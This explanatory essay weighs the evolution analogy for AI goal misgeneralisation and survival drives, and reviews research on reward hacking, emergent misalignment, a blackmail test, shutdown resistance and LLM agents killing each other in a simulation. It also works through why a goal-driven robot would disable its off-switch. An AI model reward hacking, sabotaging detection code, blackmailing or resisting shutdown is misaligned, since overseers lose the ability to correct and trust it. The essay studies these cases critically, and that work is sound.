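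Such transitions have happened before. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now pass from mother to child inside the egg and cannot survive outside the cell. Neither the mitochondria nor the host cell can leave descendants without the other, so selection acts on the two as a unit.

Dependence alone would not repeat this with AI. People depend on electricity, but a family and its power station do not reproduce together. For selection to act on pairs made up of a person and an AI system, the pairs themselves would have to meet Lewontin's conditions, including heredity, which means that new pairs would have to resemble the pairs that produced them.

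Suppose half of all families use assistant A and have three children each, while the other half use assistant B and have two. If 90% of children keep their parents' assistant and the rest switch to the other, A's share will rise from 50% to 58% in one generation. If the children choose at random, it will stay at 50%, no matter how much A helped their parents reproduce.

At present, the second case is closer to reality. Many people use the same few models and often switch between them, and developers can replace a model for everyone at once. Children do not inherit these models as they inherit mitochondria. A transition would become more plausible if families passed personal AI systems down for generations, along with what the systems had learned.

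An AI system in such a family could spread only if the family had descendants. Selection would then favour systems that helped their own families have children, even at the expense of other families.

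## Does the gap between genes' interests and human desires predict what trained AI systems will want?

Natural selection favoured whatever left more gene copies, yet it produced people who want food, sex and status, and many of them use contraception. Some AI safety researchers expect something similar from training. A system trained for one objective might pursue another, even if AI systems never reproduce or undergo blind selection.

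### How could training produce the wrong goal?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes the problem in terms of optimisers, which are systems that search through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Software that trains a neural network is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that reduce the loss. The trained network may also become one, for example if it learns to plan. It will then have an objective that no developer wrote.

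Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relationship in two lines:

θ\* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the network's weights and π for its policy, which is what the network does in each situation. O_base is the objective used in training, O_mesa is the network's own objective, and E is an average over the situations that occur. The first line picks the weights whose behaviour scores best in training. O_mesa does not appear in that line, so any internal objective that produces this behaviour in training satisfies it.

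Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. A system that seeks doors and a system that seeks red things will get the same score, however many training mazes there are. They will behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object somewhere else, where the second system will navigate skilfully to the red object.

A mistaken goal can also be close to the right one. A cleaning robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will clean well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. A robot that aims to collect dust may one day vacuum the soil out of a plant pot.

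Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an illustration, in which natural selection corresponds to the training software, inclusive fitness to the objective and the brain to the network. People make plans, but seldom to make their alleles more common, so they can decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present the comparison only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

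They also give two reasons why brains pursue substitutes for fitness, such as food and mates. The first is that pursuing substitutes takes less calculation. A child who dislikes pain will avoid stubbing a toe without having to work out, as a child who cared only about spreading its genes would, that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. The second is that early humans could not observe DNA or see how their actions affected its copying, so they would have needed an inborn concept of genetic fitness to value it. If nobody had that concept, nobody valued fitness more than others did, and selection had no variation to act on.

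The first reason also applies to AI, because a network with limited computing power may do better with a shortcut. The second applies much less, since a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. But a system can learn about an objective without pursuing it, just as biology students learn what inclusive fitness is without starting to maximise it.

### What do Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from evolution?

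Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devoted a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to the analogy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained it using food. Our ancestors' liking for sweet and fatty things led them to eat well, but people later used technology to make Oreos and Doritos. The small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them then became large.

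Their conclusion, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, needs more than this comparison. Its main premises are:

1. Many different goals would produce the behaviour that training rewards.
2. Training will usually leave a system with goals that differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. A more capable system will have new options, and some of them will turn small differences into large ones.
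4. Developers will not find and remove all the dangerous differences in time.
5. A superhuman system with such a difference could do harm that nobody can undo.

Junk food and contraception illustrate the first three. They are not evidence for the fourth, because nobody was trying to find or remove the differences between human desires and fitness. They are not evidence for the fifth either.

According to Hanson's paraphrase in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the book's core claim is that we can infer little about what a mind will want in new conditions from the fact that it evolved or was trained. Some of the book's examples show only that outcomes are hard to predict. One, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, is the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. But peahens prefer males with impressive tails,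 so the tail helps copy the genes that build it. It would have been hard to predict, but it is not a case of selection for one thing producing another. Sucralose, like Dawkins's saccharin, is a better example of that.

### Why does Quintin Pope reject the comparison?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution and AI training work too differently for us to learn anything about one from the other.

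| | Human evolution | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer process changes | Genes that help build a learning brain | The network's own weights |
| How often | Once per generation | At every step of learning |
| Who chooses the rewards | Nobody | Developers |
| Correction during learning | None from selection | Possible at any point |

Pope's first argument concerns the first two rows. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion changes, while selection changes the population's genes once. Gradient descent also acts directly on the learner, so he considers learning within a human life a much better comparison.

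He also denies that contraception shows a trained system misbehaving in a new environment. People alive today grew up in modern surroundings rather than moving to them from a hunter-gatherer life, so ancestral and modern people are more like two separate training runs, in which similar learners had different experiences. The equivalent in the maze example would be training a second system from scratch in mazes with blue doors, and it would not be surprising if that system differed from the first.

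Pope's third argument is that selection does not intervene when an individual learns something that harms its fitness. To copy human evolution, a developer would have to build a learner whose internal rewards made no reference to human values, let it do billions of times more learning than the process supervising it, and never interrupt it. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, because it would be unsafe and a bad way to produce a capable system.

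The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Supporters of the idea point out that human abilities grew much faster than evolution could improve brains. Pope attributes this to culture, which let people keep some of what earlier generations had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived each generation, 1.2 billion learning steps would leave about 120,000 for every step of selection. AI developers can't make a similar gain by preserving learning that used to be lost, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, for example by doing AI research, but says evolution is no guide to how that would happen.

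Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions, except not to use landmines.

Critics have offered other comparisons. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to computer code, which people write themselves when they build AI. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training to selective breeding, much as Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of dogs.

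### How good are the replies to Pope?

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since past cases nearly always have somewhat different causes from the present one. This is a fair objection to the claim that evolution provides "no evidence". Researchers could ignore evolution if they fully understood how networks acquire goals, but they don't, so a loosely similar case can still provide some evidence.

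*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* challenges Pope's account of evolutionary history, including his claim that what animals learn is lost when they die. Some of it survives, such as the licking habits of rats. But this correction hardly affects his main point, because selection acts on genes and not directly on what a brain has learned.

The argument about separate training runs is harder to answer, but it does not cover every case. Many women who took the contraceptive pill when it went on sale in the United States in 1960 were already adults whose desires had formed without it. The genes that help build the brain's reward system were also in a new environment, even if each brain learned afresh. A closer parallel is therefore an AI system that keeps learning after its release, guided by rewards that worked well in the laboratory.

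*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) describes gradient descent as a kind of selection that strengthens some of a network's initially random patterns of weights and weakens others. This makes gradient descent sound more like evolution, but it still changes the network's weights directly, not through a genome.

Comparing AI training to human learning within a lifetime is also only partly reassuring. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved, so they do not simply maximise the rewards that trained their brains. But their values are often easy to predict from their experience. For example, someone who grew up happily with dogs is unlikely to want a world without them.

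The most important disagreement is about how far developers can correct a system. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection could not have made them dislike it in advance, but developers can invent unusual situations, see what a system does and train it again. One of the two fictional characters in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* adds that developers constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for.

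But developers cannot test everything. For example, they cannot give a system a real opportunity to take over the world, and a system capable of doing so might recognize a fake one. Developers' ability to correct mistakes is therefore a good reason to expect AI systems to match their developers' aims better than people match their genes' interests, but dangerous differences could remain.

### Could evolution count as a success?

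Animals' brains have helped copy their genes for more than 500 million years, mostly through many partial drives. A gazelle, for example, wants to eat tender shoots but also fears the lion watching it.

Engineers sometimes borrow designs from nature, a practice called biomimetic design. In AI, this might mean giving a system separate safeguards for separate dangers instead of one rule for all of them. A household robot, for example, could have some safeguards for looking after children and others for resisting hackers.

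This is a sensible suggestion, but the animals alive today make partial drives look more reliable than they are, because animals whose inborn rewards drew them towards predators left no descendants. AI developers cannot accept so many failures. However, the number of failures isn't evidence that the problem is hard for an engineer, because selection solves easy problems by trial and error too.

Drives that each serve only part of reproduction can also stop working together when circumstances change. Sexual desire and affection for babies both helped our ancestors reproduce, but contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having a baby. Adding more drives would not have prevented this unless one of them opposed contraception.

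*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and argues that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's standard, because the population has grown from a few million 10,000 years ago to more than eight billion. If intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing and died out, we might also expect to find the ruins of cities built by earlier species, such as dinosaurs.

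Human population growth shows that a gap between desires and fitness need not be disastrous for reproduction. But selection depends on fitness relative to others in the population, not on the total number of people. The absence of dinosaur cities is also weak evidence, because perhaps no dinosaur was intelligent enough to build one.

It may also be too early to judge. South Korea's fertility rate in 2023 was about 0.72 children per woman, compared with the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. If that rate continued without immigration, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before. Selection might eventually favour people who want larger families, but this would take many generations.

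### Do people fail if they still want children?

In 2013 Gallup found that more than nine in ten American adults had children, planned to have them or wished they had. That desire may be weakening, since 47% of childless Americans under 50 told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that they were unlikely to have children, up from 37% in 2018. Still, most people's desires favour reproduction much more than the example of contraception suggests. Many couples use contraception to choose when to have children rather than to avoid having any.

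In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that parents care about their children, not their children's genomes. He asks whether parents would think almost everything of value was lost if their children moved from biological bodies to silicon. He also imagines an offer to kill you and put in your place something that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would accept, though someone who cared only about genetic fitness would gladly do so.

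Yudkowsky made a similar point in an earlier essay published on Read the Sequences. Creatures that cared only about fitness would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because they had reasoned that they needed food. A man like this today would probably spend his free time trying to donate sperm.

These examples show that people do not have genetic fitness as their goal, but not that they serve it badly. For AI, how well a system serves its training objective matters more than whether it has that objective as its goal, because a developer does not need the system to value the objective for its own sake. A nurse who cares about patients may serve a hospital better than one who cares only about the hospital's targets. The danger comes from goals that lead to good behaviour in ordinary conditions and terrible behaviour in others, and a love of children is much less likely to do that than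 a love of sugar.

Evolution therefore shows that training for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but not that this must happen or how often it would. Human evolution is only one case, and even there the size of the failure depends on whether we judge people by their aims or their results.

### What have researchers found in trained systems?

Researchers can now look for the same problem directly in AI. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a system to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end of the level, which almost exactly matches the red-door example. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels greatly reduced the problem, which supports Pope's point about correction.

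In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The wider misbehaviour did not appear when the training examples contained the same kind of code but showed the user requesting it for a computer security class.

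Betley's group chose harmful examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat during training. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. One trick was to make a program exit early in a way that the testing software counted as a pass. Such cheating is called reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the work.

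The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with fictional criminals, and when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half its responses included reasoning about pretending to be well behaved.

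Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. This is the pattern that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because testers who looked only at conversations would have thought they had fixed the problem.

Yet when the researchers simply told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who break the rules often do other bad things, and that permission to cheat removed that association. Betley's security class seems to have worked the same way.

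The experiment has limits. The researchers taught the model about cheating and selected tasks where cheating was possible, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary training. The misbehaviour was also fairly easy to detect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute looked for the effect outside Anthropic's training system and found some of it. They published their code, data and models, so other researchers can check the result without relying on an AI company.

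Evidence also suggests that developers can reverse such changes once they notice them. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in models like Betley's.

### How much can the analogy still tell us?

In 2019 there were few clear examples of a network learning the wrong goal, so an example from biology was useful for showing that this could happen. The video game now shows it more directly, and the Anthropic experiment shows that unwanted behaviour can spread far beyond what training rewarded, so neither point depends on the example of contraception.

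The analogy is also a poor guide to the details. The Anthropic model, rewarded for passing tests, began to act like a generally untrustworthy person. By analogy with people's taste for sugar, it might have been expected to crave passing tests instead. A sentence giving it permission mostly stopped the untrustworthy behaviour, and human evolution has no equivalent of telling an animal that a reward does not reflect on its character.

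The analogy with evolution may still deserve a little weight on questions that experiments cannot answer, especially what a system would do with far more power than anyone has safely given it. But researchers can reduce even that uncertainty by repeating the same tests on increasingly capable models. If the misbehaviour that survives safety training becomes rarer as models improve, that would be better evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares than any difference between genes and weights. Pope's objections to the analogy would be little reason for reassurance if that misbehaviour becomes more common or harder to detect.

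## Can a system that does not reproduce have goals or a drive to survive?

People who worry that trained AI systems will pursue the wrong goals assume that these systems can have goals. Some writers deny this because they think only living or self-replicating things have goals of their own. Others accept that a machine could pursue a goal but argue that it would have no desires to survive or dominate, since nothing in its history selected for them.

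### Does a system need its own goals to be intelligent?

Daeyeol Lee thinks present AI is not truly intelligent, because people choose the problems it solves. According to The Next Web, he calls AI systems "surrogates of human intelligence". He thinks a truly intelligent machine would look for solutions for its own sake. He also expects people to stay in control as long as computers can't physically reproduce, just as genes remain the brain's principal (the party it acts for) because a brain cannot copy itself.

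Lee's account of the brain counts against the first claim. Selection on genes shaped what animals find rewarding, yet Lee regards animals as intelligent. If serving a principal disqualified AI systems, it would disqualify brains too. He could reply that an animal consists of both its genes and its brain, so the goals belong to the whole animal. But a border collie wants to herd sheep, even though people bred that goal into its ancestors for their own purposes.

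The claim about control is even weaker, because genes cannot stop a person from deciding not to have children, and an AI system that cannot reproduce can still disobey.

### Do only living things have goals?

The biologist Johannes Jaeger proposes a different condition in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), arguing that organisms have goals because they make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces the enzymes and membranes that the metabolism itself depends on. Biologists call this autopoiesis. A bacterium swims towards food to keep this process going, and nobody gave it that aim. An algorithm, by contrast, runs on hardware it did not make and follows instructions that people wrote, so Jaeger says that its goals always come from outside.

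This condition concerns self-maintenance, not reproduction. A mule is sterile, but it keeps its own body going and so counts as an agent.

Jaeger has identified a real difference between cells and language models. A cell that stops working falls apart, whereas a model's weights stay the same on disk when nobody is using them. The model has no built-in need to do anything. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, as John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton does. But he thinks such a simulation could never be complete, because computers, unlike cells, separate software from hardware.

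The difference does not show that machines have no goals. Jaeger includes setting one's own goals in his definition of general intelligence, so his conclusion that algorithms lack general intelligence follows partly from that definition. When a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug, the agent may decide to write a test first, and try something else if the test fails. Jaeger would say these smaller goals all serve the programmer's. That may be true, but the agent could still choose one that the programmer would have forbidden.

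Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, but regards goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking as features of these systems that people will have to manage. So one can agree with Jaeger about where a machine's purposes come from without sharing his view that worries about artificial agents are a distraction.

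### Can training give a system a purpose?

The philosopher Ruth Millikan decides what something is for by looking at its history. According to Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, a thing has a "proper function" if, roughly, it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier things that did something useful, and it exists partly because they did it. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals to leave descendants.
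2. Something that already had a function produced it as a way of performing that function.

On this account, a thing's function depends more on its history than on its present abilities. A can opener too badly made to open anything is still for opening cans. Now suppose scattered molecules came together by chance and formed an exact double of you. The double's heart would pump blood, but Millikan says pumping would not be its function, because no earlier heart had helped bring it into existence.

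Millikan attributes purposes to learned behaviour and artefacts as well as to things that reproduce. A trained network can have a function under the second condition because people made it for a purpose. Whether it also acquires functions of its own depends on whether training is a kind of selection.

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) argues that selection can give things functions even if they do not reproduce. A developing brain keeps some connections between nerve cells and loses others. The connections do not reproduce, but some last longer because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them a function. He limits his theory to biology. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes a similar argument about language models, describing training as artificial selection that gives patterns of weights the function of reducing the loss.

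*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) expresses more doubt that training involves the right kind of selection. The doubt has good reason behind it, because gradient descent usually adjusts one set of weights rather than choosing among many rival sets. Reinforcement learning is closer to that kind of selection because it makes rewarded answers more likely, much as a rat learns to press a lever that delivers food. Millikan counts this kind of trial and error in animals as a source of new functions.

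Later training can also change what a system is for. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models to a product first sold for cleaning wallpaper and later developed for another use. A model that first learned to predict text may similarly gain a new function when developers train it to give helpful answers.

But having a function is not enough to have a goal, since a heart pumps blood without aiming at anything. A system has a goal in the more ordinary sense if it steers towards an outcome, reaching it from different starting points and changing its method when something gets in the way. This definition doesn't require the system to reproduce or to have a particular history, so Millikan's accidental double would have a goal when it got hungry and looked for food.

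Millikan would reply that such behaviour is only a sign of purpose, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid. She says that in the real world everything that behaves this way also has the kind of history that gives it a purpose. For AI agents, the accounts based on behaviour and on history need not conflict. An agent that works around obstacles to finish a task is steering towards an outcome, and its design and training explain why. It can therefore have a goal even though it has never reproduced.

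### Would a designed mind want to survive?

Steven Pinker thinks that a designed mind need not want power. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal comes from elsewhere. Humans have both intelligence and a desire to defeat rivals because both evolved through competition. A designed system might instead resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their intelligence to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

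The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do, and pointed out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They also argued that AI systems had not been through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

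Pinker, LeCun and Zador are right to separate intelligence from motives, which would make Lee wrong to require a particular kind of goal. However, wanting to dominate is different from wanting to survive. Female elephants may not compete for rank, but they do try to stay alive. Their example therefore shows that an animal can be intelligent without much desire to dominate, but not that it can be intelligent without a survival instinct.

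Their argument also rules out only one source of such a drive. Pinker joked that jet planes fly better than eagles but don't swoop down and seize cattle. But a jet needs fuel, and one that planned its own flights would have a reason to get some.

### Why might a machine avoid shutdown anyway?

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell argue that survival is useful for almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence, because systems with different final goals may converge on the same instrumental ones. In Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

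Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it has a 90% chance of success. If it disables the switch first, the delay spoils the coffee 2% of the time, so the robot has a 98% chance of success. A robot whose only goal is to deliver the coffee will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

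Counting outcomes suggests why so many goals might have this effect. If a system can reach any of three outcomes by staying on but only one other if somebody switches it off, and each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on in three cases out of four. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test this more carefully and found that even randomly chosen desires create some biases, including a bias towards preserving one's present desires. But developers do not choose goals at random, so we cannot infer from such results how often real systems will resist shutdown.

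In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry (2026) rejects instrumental convergence as a projection of our own evolved motives onto machines. He had also objected in Quillette that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. His main example, in the version that Human Progress published, is a chess program that tries to win but never resists when someone turns it off just before checkmate.

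The chess example is less convincing than it looks, because a chess program's failure to resist shutdown is partly due to its model of the world, which contains only a board and pieces. An AI agent working on a computer may be able to find out that somebody plans to shut it down, and how. Boudry is right that it is speculative to infer directly from "survival would be useful" that "the system will try to survive". For that to follow, the system must also plan far enough ahead, understand that shutdown would interfere with its goal, have some way to prevent the shutdown and lack a stronger reason to allow it.

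Boudry thinks developers can supply the stronger reason. They could make every goal apply only while the system is running, and add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces its reward to zero. With that rule, the coffee robot would leave the switch alone. But if people noticed its interference less than about 8% of the time, disabling the switch would still earn it more reward on average. A trained system may also pursue a goal other than the reward its designers specified, as in the maze with the red door.

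Another rule could count shutdown as a success. That would remove the robot's reason to resist, but a robot with only a 60% chance of delivering the coffee would then do better by getting someone to switch it off. Designers can therefore remove a particular reason for self-preservation, but it is difficult to do so without creating another unwanted incentive.

Developers might also want a system to protect itself to some extent. A robot that walked down stairs without trying to avoid falls would soon break. Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics requires robots to protect their own existence, and Boudry thinks developers should reject it. A narrower rule would be safer if developers could make a system follow it reliably. For example, the system could be required to avoid accidental damage but never to avoid authorised shutdown.

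### Could models copy the wish to survive from people?

LeCun and Zador wrote before most people had heard of language models trained on human writing. People evolved, and they often write about wanting to live. A model could therefore learn to act as if it wanted to survive, even though it has no ancestors that struggled to reproduce.

Boudry uses imitation to explain a well-known test of Anthropic's model Claude. The model played an email agent at a fictional company whose technology chief planned to replace it. It found evidence in his email that he was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Boudry thinks Claude simply continued the story. He says the researchers had filled it with hints that blackmail was the expected next step, such as colleagues speaking of the shutdown as if a friend were about to die.

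Boudry also explains models' apparent deception as playing a part, but again, this does not reduce the harm. He himself concludes that people should not give current AI agents unrestricted access to their emails and bank accounts.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton drew a stronger conclusion from a different test, saying that AI systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine (2026) traced this remark to a report by Anthropic. Researchers had told a chatbot to promote renewable energy no matter what, then gave it an email saying that its company would shut it down because the company no longer shared that goal. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself to another server. When Quanta asked whether Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton replied with the argument about instrumental goals. But a chatbot that copied itself to promote renewable energy would not want to survive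 as people do, because most people want to live even without such a mission.

### What did language models do when they could starve?

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed LLM agents in a simple world resembling Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of creatures competing for food. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and finding food provided 50. Agents that ran out of energy died. They could also share energy, kill other agents to take theirs, or use 150 units to produce offspring. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive or reproduce.

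When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced so often that their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents had an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the instructions listed reproduction as one of a few possible actions and gave the agents nothing else to achieve, so their reproducing is weak evidence of such a drive.

Reproduction is also hard to explain as an instrumental goal here. An agent whose only goal was to survive would have kept the 150 units, which were enough for 75 moves. Imitation is a better explanation, since stories and biology books describe creatures that find food and then multiply. One agent wrote about keeping its "colony" going, although its instructions did not mention a colony.

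In a harsher experiment, two agents began side by side with 20 units each and no food. Masumori and Ikegami repeated it with an added sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. In a third experiment, they told agents to fetch treasure but warned them that they would have to cross poison and would die soon after stepping on it.

| Model | Killed the other agent | Killed it when told this was a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
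|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami call these results evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials, even though it had almost none. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini always obeyed the order to fetch the treasure, so the poison did change the behaviour of several models. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always crossed the poison. If more capable models had stronger survival drives, we would expect these three to be among the least willing to cross.

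The samples are also small. Masumori and Ikegami do not report how many trials they ran, but the percentages and the variation in sharing fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials normally and one of six when told it was in a game. Even if the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The poison experiment also doesn't establish why an agent refuses to cross. The agent may be trying to stay alive, or it may have concluded that it would die before reaching the treasure, which would be a reason that comes from the task itself. It could also be copying what a sensible person would do after reading a warning about poison. Masumori and Ikegami themselves suggest that models learned their survival habits from human writing, and the results fit that suggestion better than they fit the term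 "instinct".

### Do language models resist shutdown?

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested language models on simple tasks that a shutdown would interrupt. The study's abstract, which a reader quoted in a discussion of Boudry's essay at Human Progress, reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to.

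The wording and position of the instructions both made a large difference. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt than in the user's message.

Boudry replied that behaviour so sensitive to wording looks like role-play rather than a stable drive. He compared it to ChatGPT writing a love letter, which does not show that ChatGPT is in love. His critic answered that a model does not need a stable drive to resist shutdown on some occasions, and that Boudry had called today's models "completely indifferent" to shutdown. The critic is right, because a model that disables a shutdown mechanism keeps itself running whether or not it is playing a role.

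Sensitivity to context is also weaker evidence for role-play than Boudry suggests, because an instrumental goal should depend on circumstances too. A model that resists shutdown only to finish a task should stop resisting when the task is finished or when shutdown would not interfere with it. But it is harder to explain why an instrumental goal would depend on where an instruction appears, so the Palisade results do not clearly favour either explanation.

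A real incident is also evidence against a general wish to survive. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test was scored.

### Which observations would separate the explanations?

An AI system might resist shutdown because selection favoured ancestors that did, because staying on helps with its task, or because it is copying people. Researchers could distinguish these inherited, instrumental and imitated drives by changing one possible cause at a time.

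| Change to the test | Inherited drive | Instrumental drive | Imitated drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Depends on the story |
| Shutdown would help complete the task | Resistance continues | The system accepts or seeks shutdown | Depends on the story |
| Neutral words replace "death" and "survival", with the same consequences | Little change | Little change | Resistance weakens |
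| The training text contains little about survival or rebellious machines | Little change | Little change | Resistance weakens |

In the second test, researchers could tell an agent that a better program will take over and complete its work as soon as it stops. An agent whose only goal is the work should then accept shutdown, whereas one with an inherited drive to survive should still resist. Boudry gives the related example of an intelligent drone whose only instruction is to find a target and blow itself up. It would have a reason to avoid damage on the way, but none to save itself once it arrived.

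No single test would be enough, because a model trained on many stories about heroic sacrifice might also accept shutdown for the good of the mission. Researchers would need to vary the story and the consequences separately. Masumori and Ikegami tried replacing "attack and kill" with milder phrases and found similar behaviour, but they do not report removing the words about agents dying.

The explanations can also combine. A model might first resist shutdown because it has copied human characters, then resist more often because doing so lets it finish more tasks and earn more reward in training. If developers kept building new systems from the ones that stayed in use longest, selection could strengthen the habit. Researchers could test for this by putting successive versions in situations where staying on doesn't help with any task.
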